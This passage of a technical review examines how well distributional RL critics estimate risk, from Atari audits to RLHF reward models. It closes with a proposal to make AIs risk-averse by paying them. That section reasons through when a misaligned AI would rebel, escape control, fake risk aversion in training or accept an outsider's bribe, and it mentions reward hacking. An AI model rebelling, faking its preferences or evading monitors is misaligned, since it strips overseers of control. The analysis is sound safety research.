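With QR-DQN, choosing by predicted CVaR was a clear improvement in Breakout but worse than choosing at random in Seaquest, where it also lost more than twice as much actual CVaR, on average, as choosing by the mean. The samples are small, with 27 to 35 states per game for QR-DQN and 14 to 18 for C51. The Seaquest result at the 10% CVaR level could be chance (p = 0.045), but at the 25% level the agent picked the safer action only 24% of the time (p = 0.0008).

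Errors in the predicted means probably explain part of this table. In Breakout, choosing by QR-DQN's predicted mean lost 1.36 of CVaR on average. If the chosen actions really had higher means, a loss of that size would require a real trade-off with a gap of at least $2 \times 0.1 \times 1.36 = 0.27$. That is well above the typical detection level, yet the audit confirmed none. More likely, the critic often ranked the means in the wrong order, and its lower quantiles happened to be a better guide to which action was better overall. If so, the 81% is weak evidence that the critic had learned anything about risk.

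### Three repairs

Prasad first tried to make a QR-DQN agent cautious by using CVaR at 25% both to choose its actions and to build its training targets. The audit refuted 98% of the agent's top predictions in Breakout, 95% in Seaquest and 88% in Asterix, and confirmed none.

Averaging the quantiles of five QR-DQN networks lowered the refutation rates somewhat, to 81%, 98% and 57%, from 95%, 100% and 95% for a single member of the ensemble. The audit also confirmed eight trade-offs in Breakout, so the game appears to contain some real risk, at least in the states this agent reached under its own policy.

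The third repair was recalibration. Prasad used some of the audited states to fit the best non-decreasing curve from predicted to measured gaps, then applied the curve to the rest. In the corridor, this enlarged the predictions, which had been too small, and kept 99% of the real trade-offs. In MinAtar, it shrank the top predictions to between 12% and 22% of their size and kept none of the real trade-offs. Prasad concludes that the critics are uninformative, since recalibration could have corrected an error of scale alone. *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds a similar limit for predicted means, where recalibration helps most if the original predictions are informative but wrongly scaled.

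However, shrinking every prediction towards zero is also the correct adjustment for a game without real trade-offs. A better test would use a game with both real and false trade-offs of similar size. Prasad had the same problem when he tried to detect false trade-offs from the predicted distributions alone. A detector with 13 features did no better than one that used only the size of the predicted gap, but it had almost no real trade-offs to learn from.

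Prasad also trained the critics directly on recorded returns from about 24 states per run. In states left out of this training, the average distance between predicted and actual quantiles fell from 2.13 to 1.12, but the share of refuted trade-offs rose from 25% to 33%. The network can evidently represent distributions closer to the real ones, but what it learned about the small differences between actions did not carry over to new states.

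The starting distance of 2.13 is more than ten times the average top prediction in Breakout. The part of this error that both actions share does not affect the excess gap, but it would still cause errors in a safety monitor that raises an alarm whenever the predicted CVaR falls below a fixed level.

### From small games to Atari and robots

Prasad also audited two public QR-DQN agents for full-scale Atari games. For Breakout, all 14 top predictions were false. The average predicted gap was 0.184, and the measured gap was zero. For Seaquest, the top predictions averaged 0.021, below the noise level of about 0.03, and the audit refuted 2 of the 14.

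These agents had trained without the randomly repeated actions that Prasad switched on for the audit. Their results show that a strong agent can predict risk that does not exist, but they do not show how well it would have learned real risk. Prasad tried to train Atari agents with repeated actions, but left them out of the audit because they did not reach competitive scores within his computing budget.

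The audit has one author, and no one seems to have replicated it independently. It used only three to five training runs per game, and the refutation rate for QR-DQN in Seaquest ranged from 64% to 100% between runs. Repeating the MinAtar part would be cheap, since Prasad has released the code and the recorded returns and reports computing costs of under $9. The method requires an environment that can restart from a saved state, and it has not yet been applied to offline agents, flow critics or agents with continuous actions.

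Haußmann and Kandemir (2026) provide a partial check for continuous actions in *Stein Variational Distributional Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents on four simulated robots and compared each critic's predictions with returns recorded under the agent's final policy. After removing any error in the mean, they measured the 2-Wasserstein distance between the predicted and actual return distributions and divided it by the standard deviation of the actual returns. A critic that predicts a single return with certainty scores 1 on this scale. The table compares IQN with their own critic, SV-DRL.

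| Robot | IQN: return | IQN: error | SV-DRL: return | SV-DRL: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 9,219 | 1.05 | 8,720 | 0.43 |
| Walker2d | 5,083 | 3.99 | 5,514 | 0.92 |
| Hopper | 2,019 | 10.36 | 2,187 | 2.25 |
| Ant | 2,411 | 0.73 | 2,429 | 0.59 |

On three of the four robots, IQN's distribution was no closer to the actual one than a prediction with no spread. Its returns were still similar to those with SV-DRL. The Hopper figures are very uncertain, with a 95% interval of 6.7 to 20.6 for IQN's error. The error measure covers the whole distribution, so it does not show how much of the error is in the lower tail.

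Haußmann and Kandemir tested for the error that Prasad's games could not reveal, in which the prediction misses a real disaster. In a small environment with known probabilities, a risky action had a 0.5% chance of leading to a catastrophe two steps later. Critics that stored 128 equally weighted points got this probability wrong by a factor of more than 100, and a quantile critic with 1,000 points by a factor of about 6. SV-DRL, which learns a smooth density and draws samples from it, was off by a factor of about 1.2. But it spread the catastrophic returns too widely, and its error in CVaR at 0.1% was 6.9, compared with 0.3 for the best rival critic with 2,048 points.

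### Intervals around a predicted return

Statistical intervals can indicate how far to trust a critic without requiring a full set of restarts, but their guarantee depends on the quantity they cover. Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Online Inference for Quantile Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, construct confidence intervals for the quantiles to which a quantile critic converges under a fixed policy. The intervals from one of their methods shrink roughly as $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ updates. These intervals measure only sampling error. In the earlier example of ten successive gambles, a critic with ten points converges to predicting a return of 200 with certainty, although a disaster happens in a third of episodes. A confidence interval for that limit would be centred on 200 however much data the agent had.

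Conformal prediction instead compares predictions with outcomes that were not in the critic's training data. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon* (Gan, Lu and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to returns.

1. They train a quantile critic on part of the data and set the rest aside.
2. For each state set aside, they add up the next $k$ discounted rewards and complete the return with a discounted sample from the critic's distribution for the state reached after $k$ steps.
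3. They record how far each of these returns lies from the critic's predicted mean.
4. For a new state, the interval is the predicted mean plus or minus the distance that covers 90% of the recorded cases.

If 90% of held-out returns lie within 12 of their predicted means, a state with a predicted mean of 50 gets an interval from 38 to 62. Standard conformal prediction assumes the old and new cases are interchangeable, which is not true of successive states in an episode or of data from a different policy. Gan and colleagues therefore draw random subsamples, weighted to resemble the new states and policy, and combine the resulting intervals.

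They prove that with unlimited calibration data, the coverage is at least

$$1 - \alpha - \varepsilon_w - \sqrt{2L\gamma^k\,\bar W}$$

where $1-\alpha$ is the intended coverage, $\varepsilon_w$ reflects errors in the weights, $L$ is the highest density that any state's return distribution reaches, and $\bar W$ is the expected value of the critic's largest 1-Wasserstein error in any state. Using more real rewards (a larger $k$) reduces the influence of the critic's errors but makes the intervals wider and the weights harder to estimate when the policies differ. Suppose $L = 0.4$, $\gamma = 0.8$, $\bar W = 0.1$ and the weights are exact. The guaranteed coverage of a 90% interval is then only 65% with one real reward and 74% with five.

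The intervals did much better than this bound in experiments. In two simulated environments, each tested 50 times, they covered close to 90% of returns for every $k$ from 1 to 5, including when the policy differed from the one that produced the data. Intervals read directly from the critic's quantiles covered too few. This is further evidence that raw quantiles can be misleading, in settings simple enough to sample actual returns easily.

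The coverage guarantee is an average over states, and the intervals in these tests have the same width in every state, so a cautious agent cannot use them to determine which of two actions is riskier. The intervals also set no limit on how bad the uncovered 10% of outcomes can be. For the risky action from the first section, an interval from 19 to 21 covers the return in 96% of cases, above the intended 90%, but excludes the loss of 80.

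## Tail estimates and risk aversion in language models

Once a language model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further by reinforcement learning. The state is the prompt plus the answer so far, and the action is the next token (a word or part of a word). The reward usually arrives when the answer is complete, and it comes from either an automatic check or a reward model, a network trained to imitate human judgments. Both are sometimes wrong, so some recent methods predict a distribution of value or reward instead of a single number, and use that distribution to limit the damage from wrong scores.

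### A critic with separate losses for each tail

*DVPO* (Zhu, Xi and colleagues, 2025) trains a language model with a quantile critic. At every token, the critic averages three output heads, each of which predicts 200 quantiles of the reward still to come. The policy learns by PPO, which makes a token more likely if its advantage is positive, meaning that the answer went better than the critic predicted. DVPO computes an advantage at each quantile level and takes the mean of the 200 results. The calculation only adds, subtracts and multiplies by constants, so this mean equals the advantage that PPO would compute from the critic's mean prediction. The policy is therefore risk-neutral, and the tails influence it only by changing how the critic learns.

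The critic's loss has eight terms, most of which treat the two tails differently. One gives extra weight to errors at the low quantiles. Another penalises a lower tail that is wider than the target's and an upper tail that is narrower. Zhu and colleagues want the critic to discount unusually low scores as noise but keep the signs of unusually good answers. If the low scores were real failures, an agent that chose by CVaR would need the critic to preserve them, because compressing the lower tail hides them.

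Two further terms, called tail calibration, compare the averages of the critic's lowest and highest quantiles with those of the target. They do not make the tails accurate. Suppose the next token is equally likely to lead to a final reward of 0 or 10, and the critic already predicts the correct reward once that token is known. The worst tenth of returns averages 0. But each sampled answer gives a target of 0 at every level or 10 at every level, so the squared error is smallest when the critic's tail average is 5. These terms pull both tails towards the mean, while the quantile loss pulls them towards 0 and 10, so the tails settle in between, at values that depend on how the losses are weighted.

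Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an open model, on science or maths questions. They counted an answer as correct if it won a majority vote among the model's own attempts, so some of the answers they counted as correct were wrong. The table gives average accuracy over seven benchmarks.

| Training questions | Before training | PPO | Best rival method | DVPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 34.6% | 37.3% | 37.7% | 39.6% |
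| Maths | 34.6% | 34.7% | 36.8% | 39.7% |

On customer dialogues, DVPO scored 86.8%, compared with 86.3% before this training and 85.2% with PPO.

The paper credits the tail terms with the largest gains, but its breakdown for the science questions supports this less clearly. With the quantile loss alone, accuracy was 36.6%, below PPO. A term that makes the three heads agree added 1.4 percentage points, about as much as all the tail terms together. Roughly half of the tail terms' contribution comes from the last step's improvement on AIME24, which is one and a half more problems solved on a 30-problem exam.

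None of these figures measures the accuracy of the predicted tails. Zhu and colleagues plot the learned distributions, which shows that the losses produced the intended shape. They could test whether that shape is correct by sampling many continuations of the same partial answer and comparing their scores with the critic's quantiles. This is possible because a language model can restart from any point in a text, which also made its workflows suitable for Tail-Influence Sampling.

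### Intervals around a reward score

A reward model scores a finished answer. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, train one to predict quantiles of the score and use their spread to decide how much each answer should influence the policy. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

The paper targets group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method without a critic. GRPO samples several answers to a prompt and computes each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's mean score from its score and dividing by the group's standard deviation. One unreliable score can therefore distort the advantages of the whole group. In one example, the prompt asks for a brief tip. A good answer scores 8, but a long, repetitive one scores 20 and raises the mean of the four answers to 9. The good answer then gets an advantage of -0.15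 and the bad one 1.66, so the model learns to write more like the bad one.

The method works as follows.

1. The reward model learns its quantiles with the pinball loss, and the median serves as the score.
2. For each answer in a held-out set, Pan and colleagues find how many neighbouring gaps between quantiles they must join, always choosing the narrowest block, to cover the recorded score.
3. They choose the number of gaps that covers the intended share of held-out scores, such as 90%.
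4. For a new answer, the width of the resulting interval measures uncertainty, and answers with wide intervals get less weight in the policy update.

This weighting does not make the model risk-averse in the sense of CVaR, because a wide interval reduces an answer's weight equally whether the answer might be excellent or terrible. Like the conformal intervals in the previous section, these intervals can leave out a rare disaster. If an answer deserves a score of 20 in 96% of cases and -80 in the rest, the narrowest interval that holds 90% of the scores has zero width, so the method would treat the answer as completely reliable. Using the outermost quantiles, at levels 0 and 100%, does not solve this, because any value at or below the lowest recorded score minimizes the pinball loss at level 0.

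Pan and colleagues report better calibration, less reward hacking (in which the policy exploits the reward model's mistakes) and better answers on three preference datasets. The held-out scores provide a check against real data, which the critic in DVPO lacks. But the coverage guarantee assumes that new answers resemble the held-out ones. Pan and colleagues are mainly concerned that a policy in training produces answers unlike those the reward model has seen, and the guarantee does not hold for such answers.

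### Risk-averse training on preference data

*A Distributional Approach to Uncertainty-Aware Preference Alignment Using Offline Demonstrations* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) goes further and uses the lower tail to choose actions. Its agent learns from a fixed set of comparisons, each recording which of two runs of behaviour a person preferred. Some runs appear in many comparisons and others in very few, so a run may rank high because of only one or two lucky wins.

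The method first estimates each run's chance of beating an average run, as a Beta distribution that narrows as comparisons accumulate. With a uniform prior, the standard deviation is 0.18 after three wins out of four and 0.04 after 75 wins out of 100. The method then combines this estimate with the comparisons to find the most probable reward for the run. Next, a reward model learns a mean and a spread for the reward at every step. Finally, a quantile critic with CODAC's penalty learns the return distribution from sampled rewards, and the policy maximises static CVaR with Lim and Malik's moving threshold.

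The weak point is how the reward model learns its spread. It draws a reward from its own prediction, refines it using the comparisons, and minimises the squared difference between the two. Xu and colleagues prove that the refinement converges to the same value $r^*$ from any starting point. If the predicted reward of a run has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the average loss is then

$$(\mu - r^*)^2 + \sigma^2$$

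Any spread in the predicted rewards increases this loss, so perfect training on the loss as written would shrink the spread to zero, even for rarely compared runs. The spread that remains must come from incomplete training or from dropout, which the reward model also uses. It may still be larger where data are scarce, and in a small grid world the model did predict more variable rewards in the risky area. But nothing makes the size of the spread match the actual uncertainty, so a CVaR computed from it does not clearly correspond to an average over any particular fraction of the worst outcomes.

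The policies nevertheless behaved more safely. In one task, a simulated four-legged robot must reach a goal, but a region on the direct route randomly disturbs its movements. The table shows results over 100 test episodes, averaged over four training runs.

| Agent | Mean return | Mean of worst 10 episodes | Steps in risky region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary preference learning | -1,815 | -3,092 | 58 |
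| New method, risk-neutral policy | -1,768 | -2,635 | 53 |
| New method, uniform Beta distribution | -2,061 | -2,577 | 44 |
| New method in full | -1,896 | -2,215 | 22 |

The full method gives up some average return for much higher returns in bad episodes, as a risk-averse agent should. These are actual returns, so the agent's bad outcomes did improve, but this does not show that the critic predicted the tail correctly. The risky region also has the fewest comparisons per run in the data, because noise makes runs through it more varied. So an agent that simply avoided unfamiliar places would do well here, but it would do badly if the unfamiliar route were the safe one.

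Xu and colleagues apply the same reasoning to language models. They argue that harmful answers are rare in the training data, so their rewards are uncertain and a risk-averse policy will avoid them. They fine-tuned models with 1.1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 10,000 examples with safety labels, then had GPT-4o compare how the models answered 280 potentially harmful prompts, with safety as the first criterion. They report fewer harmful answers than with ordinary RLHF. Distributional Preference Learning, which uses a reward distribution to represent hidden differences between raters' aims, also improved safety, but Xu and colleagues suggest that it had less to contribute because the labels all put safety first.

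The test counts which answer the judge preferred, but does not measure how bad the worst answers were or whether the predicted rewards matched human ratings at the low end. Helpful but unusual answers are also rare in the data, so the same policy has an incentive to avoid them too.

### A preference for small, sure payments

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes a different use of risk aversion, as protection against AI systems that turn out misaligned, meaning that they pursue goals their developers did not intend. Such an AI might try to escape human control because it has nothing to lose. Forethought suggests paying AIs for their work and training them to value money and computing power less the more they have. The recommended utility for wealth of $w$ dollars is

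$$u(w) = 1 - e^{-0.01w}$$

This is the exponential utility from the first section, up to a constant factor. It can never exceed 1, so even control of the universe has only slightly more utility than a few hundred dollars.

In Forethought's main example, an AI gives a rebellion a 50% chance of success, and failure would leave it with nothing. It gives the developers a 51% chance of keeping a promise to pay $x$ dollars. A risk-neutral AI that trusted the promise completely would still demand more than half the universe. The risk-averse AI cooperates if

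$$0.51\,(1 - e^{-0.01x}) > 0.50$$

which holds from about \$394 upwards. As a stream of payments discounted at 10% a year, that comes to around 10 cents a day. In general, some payment is enough whenever the AI thinks payment more likely than a successful rebellion.

A payment worth \$800 has a utility of 0.9997, so an AI sure of receiving it would rebel only if it put its chance of success above 99.97%. The next table, calculated from the same formula, shows how this threshold changes when the AI is less sure of being paid.

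| AI's trust in payment | Threshold at \$394 | At \$800 | At \$1,600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 50.0% | 51.0% | 51.0% |
| 90% | 88.2% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| 99% | 97.1% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| 100% | 98.1% | 99.97% | 99.99999% |

Beyond a few hundred dollars, larger offers change little unless the AI is almost certain of being paid.

### What such an AI would have to estimate

All of these probabilities are the AI's own estimates. Forethought does not connect its proposal with distributional learning or treat the AI's overconfidence as an estimation error. It does recommend paying far more than necessary in case developers misjudge the AI's risk aversion, trust or confidence. It accepts that a very powerful AI may be too confident to buy off, but argues that weaker AIs should be less confident because an apparent opportunity might be a test and monitors might be watching.

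The formula nevertheless implies that an AI with exactly the intended preference would still rebel if it underestimated a small chance of failure. Suppose the AI is sure it will be paid \$800 for cooperating, and rebellion fails once in 100 attempts. The true utilities are 0.9997 for cooperating and 0.99 for rebelling, so the AI should cooperate. But if it estimates the chance of failure at 1 in 10,000, it rebels, because the break-even point is about 1 in 3,000. An extra \$230 lowers the break-even point tenfold, but only for an AI that has no doubt about payment, and no payment deters an AI that thinks failure is impossible. The agent in the first section had the same problem, since it applied the right risk measure to the wrong odds.

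Larger errors matter at lower levels of trust. An AI that is 95% confident that it will be paid, and thinks its rebellion has a 99% chance of success, will rebel whatever it is offered, even if the true chance is 60%. An AI that instead overestimates its risk of failure is more willing to cooperate.

The preference depends even more on rare events when losses are possible, because this utility has no lower limit. In one of Forethought's examples, an AI wants blue paperclips and dislikes red ones, and the same utility function applies to the number of blue paperclips minus the number of red ones. The AI gives up a near-certainty of any number of blue paperclips to avoid a 1 in 100 million chance of 2,000 red ones. If the safe option has zero utility, the break-even probability is $e^{-20}$, or about 2 in a billion. An AI that estimates the chance at 1 in a billion therefore takes the gamble,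 and no practical amount of experience would settle which estimate is correct.

Such estimates could also affect whether an AI follows ordinary instructions. Forethought calculates that an AI with a 90% chance of receiving and spending its pay even in a catastrophe would follow instructions that multiply the risk of catastrophe by up to about 10. With a 99.9% chance, the limit is about 1,000. An instruction that adds a risk of one in a million to an existing risk of the same size doubles the total, which is well within either limit. But if the AI underestimates the existing risk as one in a billion, the instruction appears to multiply it by 1,001, and the AI may refuse. Partly for such reasons, Forethought advises against combining this utility with unconstrained maximisation of human welfare.

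### Training and testing the preference

The proposal starts with established techniques, such as training the AI on documents that describe AIs as risk-averse or on answers to hypothetical choices. A more ambitious method, Resource Lottery Training, offers the AI gambles for real money, such as \$4 for sure or an even chance of \$10, and trains it to choose the option with the higher desired utility. Trainers can score these choices accurately only if they know the probabilities the AI assigns. Forethought warns that an AI trained on clear odds might be cautious at a roulette table but not when it considers rebelling.

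Its alternative, Payment-Augmented Reinforcement Learning (PARL), pays the AI during ordinary training. Each payment is just large enough to raise the AI's utility in proportion to the reward it has earned. Without discounting, and with wealth $A$ before the payment, the rule is

$$P = \frac{1}{0.01}\ln\frac{1}{1 - \beta\, r\, e^{0.01A}}$$

where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ sets the scale. With $\beta = 0.1$ and no initial wealth, the first reward of 1 pays \$10.54, the second \$11.78 and the ninth \$69.31, because a richer AI needs more money for the same gain in utility. A policy that earns more reward on average then also has a higher expected utility, so trainers do not need to know the AI's beliefs.

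PARL pays an AI according to what happens, so an AI that misjudges the odds earns less, and training can correct the error. Some tasks have only two possible results, which would leave the AI no risk to balance. For these, Forethought suggests letting the AI bet on its own success, which would also penalise overconfidence. The correction still depends on failures occurring in training. If an action fails on average once in 1,000 tries, which is three times the rate at which it would break even with a sure \$800, there is a 61% chance that 500 tries include no failure. Developers also cannot safely let an AI practise real takeovers.

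Researchers can test whether risk aversion carries over from small stakes to large ones. Forethought suggests training on prizes below \$1,000 and testing on prizes of up to \$100,000. It also cites initial experiments by Zhang and colleagues (2026), *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, in which risk aversion learned at low stakes carried over substantially, though imperfectly, to astronomically high stakes across several training methods. This is encouraging evidence about what the models prefer, but a model could pass such a test and still misjudge the odds of a real opportunity.

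Critics object that an AI might only pretend to be risk-averse during training, and then the test would not reveal even its preference. Forethought replies that risk aversion is simple and may develop before an AI can pretend. It cites, as suggestive evidence, an experiment by Betley and colleagues in which 32 training examples were enough to make GPT-4o choose cautiously between gambles.

Another objection is that risk aversion merely postpones rebellion until success is more likely. Forethought answers that developers could meanwhile pay AIs to reveal their misalignment and help make later systems safe. This works only if the AIs recognise that a rebellion would probably fail.

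Critics also worry that outsiders could bribe an AI that works for small sums. Forethought argues that the AI would trust its developers more and that outsiders could not make up for this by offering more. In its example, an AI that trusts its developers at 51% and an outsider at 50% prefers \$394 from the developers to the whole universe from the outsider. But if the AI overestimated the outsider's reliability by two percentage points, it would accept the bribe.
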